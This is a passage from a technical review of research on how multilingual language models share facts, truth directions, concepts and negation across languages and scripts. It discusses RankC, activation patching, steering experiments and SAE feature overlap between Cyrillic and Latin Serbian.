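where j and k run from 1 to N. RankC is the average over all questions. With ten candidates, the weights are 0.63 for the top candidate, 0.23 for the top two and 0.09 for the top three. If two languages agree on everything except the order of the first two candidates, the question scores 0.37. Two unrelated rankings would score about 0.16 on average. The average for BLOOM-3b was 0.25, the lowest of the three main models and not far above that level.

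In the other two, mT5-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large, English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Catalan were fairly consistent with one another. So were Vietnamese and Turkish, which are unrelated to these languages but share their alphabet. Qi and colleagues therefore measured how many subword tokens each pair of languages shares. They split the same parallel texts with the model's own tokenizer and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the resulting vocabularies. The table gives the correlation of RankC with this overlap and other kinds of similarity, across the language pairs of the 53-language version.

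| Model | Shared subwords | Language family | Geography | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| mT5-large | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

When Qi and colleagues measured the overlap on a separate collection of translated sentences, it still correlated with RankC at 0.61 to 0.65. Russian and Ukrainian were the most consistent pair in BLOOM-3b, with an overall overlap of 0.76. But when asked where David Cameron worked, the model chose London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian, and the two questions had an overlap of only 0.17. Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared subword embeddings.

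Names offer an even simpler explanation for part of the correlation. The candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for" are Apple, Nintendo, Google, WWE, Alexandria, Germany, Yahoo, Berlin, BBC and Microsoft. Seven of the ten are the same in English, Dutch and French. A model that ignored the question and ranked these strings by how common they are would produce similar rankings in all three languages and get a high RankC. RankC deliberately leaves out accuracy, so it can't distinguish this case from shared knowledge.

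In an editing experiment in the same paper, Qi and colleagues held the names constant. They changed BLOOM-3b's weights to insert false facts in English, choosing facts whose subject and object had the same tokens in every language tested, including Greek. After they inserted "Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft", Microsoft's share of the combined score of Microsoft and Apple was 0.81 in English, 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but only 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek. Before the edit, it was 0.07 or less in all five languages. The other five facts followed the same pattern, sometimes with smaller gaps.

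So identical names are not enough for a fact to spread. Spanish and Vietnamese had a RankC with English of about 0.5, and Hungarian and Greek about 0.25, so consistency predicted where the edit would spread. But the model may have learned Hungarian and Greek poorly, or the rest of the sentence may have lacked shared subwords, and six facts in four languages are not enough to separate these explanations.

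Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, adapted knowledge-editing methods to measure how far several languages use the same representation of a fact. Languages with highly consistent answers did not necessarily share a representation, especially when their scripts differed, and similarity of script was a dominant factor in sharing. A model can therefore give the same answer in two languages because it has learned the fact separately in each. This weakens RankC as evidence for a common representation, even where names can't explain the agreement.

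*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) isolates the effect of the name by replacing only the subject of a sentence with its equivalent in another language. It uses RankC to compare how the model ranks answers with and without the switch. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any change in the ranking must come from the subject. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) also linked consistency to how well a model aligns entities across languages, and improved consistency by substituting the English name of the subject.

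Newer models complicate Qi and colleagues' finding that model size hardly affects consistency. In the BLOOM series, a fivefold increase in parameters raised average RankC by only 2 percentage points. Ahmad and colleagues instead measured consistency as the share of true-or-false claims judged correctly in English that a model also judges correctly in another language. This share was 75.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% for one with 70 billion. For Mistral models, the share rose from 71.5% at 7 billion parameters to 88.3% at 24 billion, although the larger of two Gemma models did worse than the smaller. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the newer results suggest that low consistency is not a fixed property of multilingual models.

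### Names in a truth direction

A truth direction is a concept direction whose contrast set consists of true and false statements. By the cancellation rule, names cancel if they are equally common in both halves of the set. For example, the true half could state that Toronto is in Canada, Lima is in Peru, Osaka is in Japan and Porto is in Portugal. All of these names have the same form in English and Dutch. The false half could swap the countries in pairs, so that Toronto is in Peru, Lima in Canada, Osaka in Portugal and Porto in Japan. The names then cancel because every city and country occurs once in each half.

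Suppose the researcher instead makes all four false statements by writing "Cuba". The cities still cancel, but Cuba occurs in every false statement and no true one, while each correct country occurs in a quarter of the true statements. If every name has an effect of length 1 and these effects are orthogonal, the names add a part with squared length

S = 1² + 4 × (1/4)² = 1.25

With a shared truth part of C = 1 and a language-specific part of U = 1, the cosine between the English and Dutch directions rises from 0.50 to 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69. If the model represented truth entirely separately in the two languages, C would be 0 and U would be 2, and the cosine would still be 1.25 / 3.25 = 0.38 instead of 0.

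Comparing English with Mandarin only partly solves this problem, because the change of script removes the effect of a name's spelling but not the effect of what it refers to. The Mandarin name 古巴 shares no tokens with "Cuba", but a model may have learned that both refer to the same country. The English and Mandarin directions would then have a common part that represents Cuba rather than truth, and removing it requires balancing the names.

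### The wording-only floor

A surface floor can reveal such imbalances in a truth dataset. Garg computed one for each of the datasets of Marks and Tegmark (2023), who reported that truth has a linear direction in Llama-2 and that probes for it transfer between datasets. Garg represented each statement as a list of its words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, weighted by how distinctive they are. Garg then trained several simple predictors to classify statements from these lists, chose the best one using held-out training statements, and scored it once on the test set.

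This surface floor was 46% on statements about which country a city is in and 45% on their negated versions. Both are consistent with guessing, so the names in that set evidently reveal little about the label. On statements comparing numbers, wording alone reached 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", so a probe trained and tested on either set shows almost nothing about truth. The floor was 65% for statements about what Spanish words mean and 62% for a collection of common claims.

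The floor for transfer comes from training the same predictors on one dataset and testing them on another, as Marks and Tegmark did with their probes. The probes in the table are difference-in-means probes on two sizes of Llama-2.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
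| cities and negated cities | negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| cities | negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the top two rows, the probes are almost perfect even though wording learned from one dataset is useless on the other, which is good evidence that they use something beyond the text's surface. In the bottom two rows, the floor is below chance because the surface cues reverse. The negated set repeats every city-country pair with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a predictor that has memorised "Paris" with "France" as true gets the negated statement wrong. The 70B probe's 37% is close to what this memorisation would produce, even though the same model's probe transfers well when its training data include negated statements.

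All the statements in these datasets are in English, apart from the Spanish words they quote, so Garg measured transfer between topics, not languages. A predictor trained on the wording of English statements and tested on Dutch ones would detect an imbalance such as the one with Cuba. On Mandarin statements, it would perform at about chance because the names no longer match, so it would miss an imbalance that the model can still use. A better baseline for comparing English with Mandarin would replace each name with a label for the entity it refers to, using the same label in every language.

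### Truth probes in eight languages

Ahmad and colleagues trained truth probes in eight languages that use four scripts (English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Turkish, Arabic, Chinese and Russian). They took 1,500 claims from the 53-language version of BMLAMA, half of them true, and made the false ones by inserting a wrong answer, such as a name, from the candidate list. For each language and each of eight models, they trained a linear probe on 750 claims and tested it on the other 750. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

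The probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The models' judgments, measured by their preference for the word "TRUE" over "FALSE", were worse, at 0.870 and 0.823. The gap was largest for Arabic in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, where the model's judgments scored 0.523 and the probe 0.871. The activations there separated true from false claims, although the model's answers hardly did.

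This is evidence that truth is linearly readable in languages with different scripts, but not that those languages share one direction, because Ahmad and colleagues trained and tested each probe in a single language. The claims are the same in all eight languages, so probes that relied on some names appearing more often in true or false claims would also score well in every language. Labels are somewhat imbalanced within the sentence templates, but always choosing the more common label for each template would be right only 53% of the time. Names need a separate check, because a country can appear in both the training and the test claims. The non-English claims are translations, which raises the same difficulties as translated truthfulness benchmarks.

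In the paper's main method, Ahmad and colleagues subtracted a language's mean activation, rotated the result and added the English mean, at up to three layers per language. They computed the rotation from the 750 training claims to bring each translated claim as close as possible to its English original. The models' AUROC outside English rose from 0.820 to 0.853, and the rotation without the shift in means achieved about three quarters of this gain. Pairing claims at random before computing the rotation lowered AUROC to 0.621, and a random rotation of the same size lowered it to 0.658. The gain from the fitted rotation is indirect evidence that not every language already expressed truth along the direction that the models read out in English. If they all had, a rotation should not have helped this much.

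The two claims in each pair name the same entities and have the same truth value, so the rotation may partly align representations of places. Shared spelling can't explain the improvement in Arabic, where the small Llama went from 0.523 to 0.841. A stricter test would compute the rotation from claims about one set of countries and evaluate it on claims about others.

Ahmad and colleagues also ran into an error that could have produced perfect similarity between languages. One model initially loaded with a tokenizer that silently discarded all non-Latin text, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty and would have produced identical activations. They now convert every prompt to tokens and back before recording anything, and require the text to return unchanged.

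## Word translation and negation tested by intervention

A cosine between two directions, or a probe that works in eight languages, shows what a model's activations contain but not whether the model uses that information. Interventions such as activation patching can test this. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) applied patching to single-word translation, where the concept and the language can be varied independently.

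### Prompts that translate one word

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) introduced the type of prompt that Dumas and colleagues use. It lists a few words with their translations, then a word without one. For example, after the French "fleur" and the label 中文 ("Chinese"), the model should write 花 (flower). Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 without changing any activations and found that the middle layers decoded to "flower" before the last layers produced 花. This was an early observation of the English routing that Schut and colleagues later measured.

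To distinguish English from the output language, Wendler and colleagues needed answers that belong to only one language, unlike the token "an", which is common in English, French and German. They considered Chinese the cleanest case because it has no spaces and many single-token words, and they selected 139 of these words whose English translations are also single tokens. They translated the list into other languages and discarded every word that starts with the same token as its English version. This left 115 words in Russian, 104 in German and 56 in French, which has many words that begin like English ones. Russian lost words despite its different alphabet, so shared spelling probably does not explain every loss.

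### Changing the language and the concept separately

Dumas and colleagues pair two prompts that differ in both the word and the languages. In their example, the source prompt translates "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Each contains five solved examples. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the activation at the last token after layer j.
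2. Run the model on the target prompt and replace the activation at its last token after layer j with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from the replaced activation.
4. Record the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese, and repeat for every layer.

The table shows the pattern for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, over 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Effect of the patch |
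|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | none |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | new language, same concept |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | new language, new concept |

At the last token, the model therefore determines the output language before the concept. The middle stage was shorter or weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, so language and concept processing seem to overlap more in these models.

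In this experiment, the model never outputs "book" in Chinese. To get that output, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the French word for "lemon". They replaced its activations at layer j and all later layers with those recorded at the German word for "book". The rest of the target prompt still specified Chinese as the output language, and the model answered 书 (book) with high probability for every starting layer up to 15. Patching from a later layer doesn't have this effect because the prompt's last token has already taken in the information from the word.

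These results show that language and concept can change separately. They don't show that the concept is the same in every language, because the model could represent the patched word as a German word and translate it into Chinese.

### Overlapping answers and the role of Chinese

Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of a concept in a language by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words for that concept in that language. They took the words from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, which lists "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as French words for "shop". First tokens can be ambiguous. If a tokenizer starts both "libro" (book) and "limone" (lemon) with "li", a high probability for "li" does not show which concept the model is predicting.

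The researchers therefore skipped every pair of concepts whose answers shared a token in any language of the experiment. They applied the same rule to a concept's words in different languages, including English, so that an Italian answer could not count as an English one. The rule keeps the measured answers distinct, but the source words for one concept can still resemble each other across languages. For example, German "Hand" and Dutch "hand" differ only in the capital letter.

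Because the target prompt translates into Chinese, the change of concept can't be explained by the model copying a spelling from the source prompt. If the target prompt translated into Spanish, the answer "libro" would be spelled the same as the Italian word, and a model could produce it by copying. The source prompt translates from German to Italian and contains no Chinese characters, so 书 must come from what the model has learned about the meaning of the German word.

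### Averaging a concept over languages

To test whether the concept itself is shared, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for the same word from prompts in several languages. If the activation in language i is z_i = c + u_i, with the same concept part c in every language, the average over k languages is

(1/k) Σ z_i = c + (1/k) Σ u_i

Suppose c and the u_i are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. The concept then accounts for half of the squared length of a single activation, but 1 / (1 + 1/5) ≈ 83% of the squared length of an average over five languages. If each language instead had its own version of the concept, the average would mix five versions, each at a fifth of its usual strength, and translation should get worse.

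The source prompts were for translation from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt was again for translation from French to Chinese. With the activation averaged over the source prompts, the probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single German source. When Dumas and colleagues instead averaged activations from five German–Italian prompts with different example words, the probability did not rise. The gain therefore requires averaging over several languages, not just more examples. They found the same improvement in five other models, the largest of which was Llama-2-70B.

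One surface explanation remains for the gain. Chinese is among the source languages, so one of the five averaged words is 书, the correct answer. The model could partly copy it, and the German–Italian control would not detect this because it contains no Chinese.

Copying is less likely to explain the results of a further experiment, in which Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged activations into a prompt for a dictionary definition and let the model write it. For definitions in French, one set of averages came from words in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, so the model could not have copied the definitions from those words. A separate language model scored how similar the results were to BabelNet's definitions. Llama-2-7B's definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when the prompt contained the word itself.

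### Homographs, ambiguous words and apparent gains

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They object that earlier studies relied on word pairs translated by a language model. But Dumas and colleagues name BabelNet as the source of their translations. Körner and colleagues used nouns from Multi-SimLex, a word list with human translations, and combined two concepts only if their translations had no words in common. They also compared whole words instead of first tokens, because "organ" and "organizer" may start with the same token.

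Native speakers checked the answers, and some apparent gains in translation had other causes. Without a patch, the model often copied French words that look English, such as "coin" (corner) and "course" (here, racing). Early in training, it tended to copy words in general rather than translate them. It also copied "tour" without a patch, but translated it correctly as "tower" when patched with the averaged activation. The patch also changed its translation of "avocat" from "avocado" to "attorney", the expected answer.

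In both cases, the patch replaces the activations for an ambiguous French word. Other languages have different words for "tower" and "tour", and Spanish distinguishes "abogado" (attorney) from "aguacate" (avocado). Averaging over such words retains their shared sense. The patched model then solves an easier task, so its higher accuracy does not show that it translates French better. The same effect may explain part of the gain in the earlier experiment, because a single German source word can also be ambiguous, such as "Schloss", which means both "lock" and "castle".

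A word list may give only one of several correct translations. Multi-SimLex gives "wife" for "femme", so the model's answer "woman" counts as an error. This problem, which Körner and colleagues report, affects every automatic score based on word lists, including the baseline without a patch.

Their choice of source languages also reduces the risk of copying. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average, so the answer was never one of the source words. However, the average still included Cantonese when the output was Chinese, and the two languages share many written words. Russian is the cleaner test because it was the only language in the study written in Cyrillic. Patching improved accuracy most for English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. Körner and colleagues suggest that this order reflects how closely each output language aligns with the shared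 concept space, but overlap in written form could also explain it.

### A direction for negation

Negation is useful for separating meaning from form because its most common markers look nothing alike across languages. English has "not", French "ne … pas", Vietnamese "không" and Chinese 不. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) extracted a negation direction for each of these languages from six models and used the directions to change the meaning of translations.

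Their contrast sets consist of sentence pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote 350 pairs separately in each language, without translating them. The researchers used 150 pairs to compute a difference-in-means, 100 to choose settings and 100 for testing, with no predicate in more than one group. They took the read-out at the first token of the negated verb or adjective.

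The activations came from prompts with an English instruction to translate the sentence. While the model translated a test sentence, Nguyen and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token of the sentence in one layer. A positive multiple should make an affirmative sentence negative, and a negative multiple should do the reverse. They counted a change as successful only if the translation had the intended polarity, was in the right language, was not repetitive and kept the rest of the content.

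The table gives the success rates in percent for adding and removing negation, with the direction and the test sentences in the same language.

| Model | Adding: English | Adding: Vietnamese | Adding: French | Adding: Chinese | Removing: English | Removing: Vietnamese | Removing: French | Removing: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 86.9 | 65.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
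| Gemma-3-4B | 98.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 95.9 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 97.0 | 92.7 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 74.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 |

Random directions of the same length never added negation in the typical run and removed it in at most 8% of cases, so the effect depends on the direction, not just on the size of the disturbance.

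### Transfer between negation words

In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, the English direction also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, adding negation in 93 to 100% of cases and removing it in 88 to 99%. Transfer was sometimes less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B's French direction removed negation from 95% of French sentences but only 43% of English and 49% of Chinese ones. English directions from three models also added negation to translations from Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian at least 85.6% of the time and removed it at least 88.0% of the time.

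Shared tokens are an unlikely explanation. By the cancellation rule, the main surface feature left in the direction is the negation word, which differs between languages. It therefore belongs to the language-specific part u in the additive model, not the shared surface part s.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish negative from affirmative sentences. Probes in the middle layers were always right within a language, which means little because a program that searches for "not" would do equally well. The probes also transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of languages. A program that searches for English "not" would do no better than guessing on Chinese sentences, so the surface floor for transfer is close to 50%. Steering was effective in a narrower range of layers than probing, so information that a probe can read in a layer may have little influence on the output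 there.

The sentences could still share non-lexical features across languages. A negative sentence usually has one more word than its affirmative version, often directly before the predicate. One SAE feature in Gemma-3-4B shows that position may play a small role. It fired on "not", "pas", "không" and 不, almost exclusively in negative sentences, but it also fired 41 times on 很 ("very") in 150 affirmative Chinese sentences, where 很 takes the place of 不. Such a positional feature could raise a cosine or help a probe, but it would not by itself explain why a translation gains the word "not".

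Steering with this SAE feature also succeeded in at least 91% of cases in all four languages. Nguyen and colleagues selected it as the best of the features they tested, most of which had little effect. A feature can fire in several languages without having a causal effect, and they cite earlier work in which most SAE features that recurred across languages failed to transfer causally.

### Prefixes and antonyms in translations from Chinese

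In a small set of Chinese sentences, the effect goes beyond the word "not". These sentences contain 不, but the model's ordinary English translation expresses the negation with a prefix or an antonym. For example, 不愿意 becomes "unwilling", 不满意 becomes "dissatisfied" and 不常 becomes "rarely". The six models produced 44 such translations on the evaluation sentences. Nguyen and colleagues had excluded these translations from the success rates because their automatic rules detected only explicit negation words.

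Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of the 44 cases (68%). In Qwen3-4B, "unwilling to participate" became "want to participate", and "rarely order takeout" became "often order takeout". A direction that only lowered the probability of "not" in the output could not have caused these changes. But the subtraction could have worked by weakening the effect of 不 on the model's reading of the sentence. The Chinese sentences all contain an explicit negation word, so these cases don't show that the model represents "unwilling" in an English source sentence in the same way.

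### What intervention adds to a cosine

The same study contains a clear case where cosine overstates the similarity between languages. In each Gemma model, one of the thousands of activation coordinates is far larger than the rest. Nguyen and colleagues computed the cosines with and without that coordinate, and for comparison did the same with the largest coordinate of the other models.

| Model | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate | Mean cosine with it | Mean cosine without it |
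|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The additive model explains the high values. If the large coordinate carries 89% of the squared length in two languages and the remaining 11% has a cosine of 0.643, the total is 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.643 = 0.96, the value for Gemma-3-4B. This coordinate comes from the model, not the texts, but it affects the cosine in the same way as a surface confound. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it and restored the direction's length, success rates in the Gemma models changed by less than one percentage point on average. Intervention can therefore show, as a cosine cannot, that a large shared component has little effect on the behaviour.

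However, success rates above 90% are compatible with substantial language-specific parts in the directions, because Nguyen and colleagues added between two and six times the natural difference between negative and affirmative sentences. With a multiple of 4 and a cosine of 0.64, a direction from another language pushes the activation about 4 × 0.64 = 2.6 natural differences along the language's own direction, if both directions have the same length. At the same multiple, even a cosine of 0.25 would give a push of one full difference.

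The intervention also does not show how much the result depends on the prompt. All four negation directions come from sentences under the same English instruction, so any interaction between the instruction and negation would remain in all of them, as with other shared templates. Changing the target language had almost no effect on the English direction (the cosines were at least 0.99), but Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the task or the language of the instruction. The shared component could therefore be specific to translation, or close to the English representation of "not".

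Dumas and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt format directly. They took activations from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, and inserted them at the last token of a real translation prompt. The model still translated correctly when they did this at layers up to 11. When the activations came from a bare fragment of the layout without examples, the probability of the correct answer fell from layer 4 onward. The early activations at this position seem to carry information about the layout, mainly that a translation comes next. The layout does not determine whether the model writes 书 or 柠檬, so it does not explain the transfer of the concept. But it may help the model use the transferred activation, and the definition experiment changed the layout only partly, since both kinds of prompt put the word in quotation marks.

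The choice of data also limits the conclusions. Translated word lists mostly contain concepts that every language has a word for, which biases the results towards shared concepts. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge not testing words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Nguyen and colleagues avoided translation when they computed their directions, but a single language model wrote the sentences in all four languages and may have given them similar content and phrasing. They also tested the English directions on 216 more natural sentences from a collection that has each sentence in every language. On these, Gemma-3-4B succeeded in at least 91% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B's lowest success rate was 58%, for adding negation to Vietnamese sentences. These rates are probably slightly too high, because human evaluators of Gemma-3-4B's outputs rejected 106 of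 1,728 that the automatic judge had accepted, and accepted only 3 that it had rejected.

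## Serbian in two scripts and romanized Hindi

When Dumas and colleagues moved a concept from a German prompt into a Chinese one, the language and the script changed together. Serbian is written in two alphabets, so researchers can change only the script. For example, "Mačka spava na stolu" and "Мачка спава на столу" are the same sentence ("the cat is sleeping on the table") in Latin and Cyrillic script.

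Both alphabets have 30 letters, which correspond one to one. Three Latin letters (lj, nj and dž) consist of two characters, so converting Latin to Cyrillic is occasionally ambiguous. In "injekcija" (injection), for example, the n and the j are separate letters. Converting Cyrillic to Latin always gives exactly one result. Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts, lack such a clean mapping and also differ in vocabulary, as Karne points out.

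Some letters look the same in both alphabets, but computers store them as different characters. The name "Maja" looks identical in Cyrillic and Latin script, but all four characters differ between the two, so a tokenizer produces different tokens. Both versions of a sentence use the same characters for punctuation and digits.

### Thirty sentences and five models

Karne's first dataset has 30 English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all 7 to 13 words long. Google Translate translated them into Serbian Cyrillic, and a language model reviewed the translations. A fixed rule converted the Cyrillic into Latin letters, so any translation errors the review missed would affect both scripts equally.

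For each sentence, Karne passed the activation at the last token through an SAE with 65,536 features and recorded which were active. The table gives the mean Jaccard similarity of the active features for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, averaged over three or four layers per size. Where the data contain two versions of a comparison, such as a paraphrase pair in each script, the table gives their mean.

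| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
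| unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

If two sentences activate the same number of features, a Jaccard similarity of J means that they share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of them. The two versions of a sentence so share about 73% of their features, and unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts share 44%. The models therefore represent much of a sentence the same way in either alphabet.

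Karne also concludes that changing the script matters less than paraphrasing. This is true on average and in the three larger models. But in the 270M model, changing the script lowered the overlap more than paraphrasing did (0.50 compared with 0.61), and in the 1B model the two had about the same effect. Larger models seem to learn to treat the scripts alike.

A model could also have learned the link between scripts by seeing the same passages in both. Karne therefore compared each sentence with its paraphrase in the other script, a pairing that should be rare in training data. The overlap was still 0.47 on average, well above 0.28. The gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences was 0.26 in the 27B model but only 0.07 in the smallest model (0.49 compared with 0.42), so the evidence against memorisation is weak for the smallest model.

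### A full stop shared by both scripts

The activations are read at the last token, so the results depend on what that token is. Karne does not print the sentences or mention their punctuation. If they end in a full stop, as written sentences normally do, the activations for both scripts are read at the same token, with the same embedding, and the comparison is not fully script-disjoint.

Suppose each sentence activates 60 features at its last token, and 20 of them respond to the full stop. Two unrelated sentences that share only those 20 features have a Jaccard similarity of 20/100 = 0.20 instead of 0. Two versions of one sentence that also share half of their remaining 40 features have a similarity of 40/80 = 0.50, compared with 20/60 = 0.33 without the full-stop features. The full stop raises both figures by a similar amount, so it could explain much of the baseline similarity between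 unrelated sentences, but not the gap above that baseline.

An English sentence would end in the same full stop, but unrelated Serbian and English sentences overlap by only 0.19, so at least 0.09 of the 0.28 baseline for unrelated Serbian sentences must come from something else. Karne suggests that the models recognise both scripts as Serbian. Another possibility is that the Serbian sentences resemble each other in length and in how the tokenizer splits them.

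A final full stop would also make the script look less important than it is, because the token at the read-out position would belong to neither alphabet. In the 27B model, unrelated Serbian sentences overlapped by 0.21 whether or not they shared a script, and hardly any of the features active at the read-out position seem to mark the script. A read-out at the last letter of the last word would probably contain more script features. Removing the final punctuation from all sentences would be a simple way to check this.

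### Separating script, wording and language

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated the experiment with 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of English news, textbook and travel sentences with professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts.

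This factorial design allows one property to vary at a time. For example, the baseline for script is a pair that shares a script but not a language, wording or meaning. The table gives the mean overlap across all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

| Property that differs | Texts compared | Baseline pair | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| script | a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | unrelated Serbian and Russian sentences, both in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
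| wording | an English sentence and its English paraphrase | none | 0.66 |
| language | the Serbian and Russian versions, both in Cyrillic | unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.50 |
| script, wording and language | an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.34 |

The script comparison is the cleanest, and its baseline was about 0.21. The appendix gives 0.63 instead of 0.66 for wording, which does not change the order. The language comparison mixes several effects. Different translators probably produced the Serbian and Russian versions, so word choice differs too, which lowers the overlap. Related words can raise it, since some, such as вода (water), are spelled the same in both languages.

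The last row tests for meaning, because the two texts share only their content, apart from digits and punctuation. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with an average baseline of 0.13. Karne emphasises this comparison, but 0.57 is the value at the best layer and 0.13 is an average over all of them. An editing note, "double check this", remains next to the claim in the paper's introduction. The average overlap of 0.34 is a fairer match for the baseline and is still more than twice as high, so a substantial part of the features follows meaning even when the form of the text changes completely.

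Most of the English example sentences in the paper end in a full stop, so the read-out position was usually a full stop. Karne also tried averaging over all tokens, where one full stop matters much less in a sentence of 26 to 45 tokens. The order of the four comparisons stayed the same, while the overlap rose from 0.63 to 0.79 for wording and from 0.34 to 0.46 for meaning. The full stop is therefore unlikely to have produced the order. How far meaning exceeds its baseline remains unclear, because Karne plots the averages only against the baselines for the last token.

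The average Serbian sentence takes 45.0 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin letters. Sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly less overlap between scripts, but this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

The script result also depends on the model. The mean overlap between scripts was 0.65 in Gemma-3-1B and 0.72 in Gemma-3-12B, but 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. Karne attributes the lower Llama score to the model being smaller than Gemma-3-27B, but size cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3-1B is smaller still and scored higher. The Llama measurements also used a different kind of SAE, and changing the SAE settings for Gemma-3-27B moved its score from 0.73 to as low as 0.66.

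Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian. Two native speakers of each language then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning of the original and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian paraphrases without changes, and corrected the others, usually by changing one to three words. Of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, 74 had an error of meaning.

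Some errors probably remain, because only 100 paraphrases per language had two judges. In the Serbian set, 23 of these 100 drew an objection from only one judge. On average, each judge therefore missed 11 or 12 paraphrases that the other objected to, so a second judge would probably have objected to about 23 of the 200 paraphrases that had only one. This has little effect on the results in the table, because none of the four comparisons uses a Serbian paraphrase.

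The design controls for script but not for translation. The Serbian and Russian texts are professional translations from English, and any translationese in them may make the languages look more alike than native-authored text would. This does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since both versions are the same translation.

### Feature labels that miss Serbian

Researchers usually learn what an SAE feature represents from a short label, which a language model writes after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. If a label such as "Olympic athletes" is correct, the feature should be active whenever that concept appears, in any language or script. Karne tested this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

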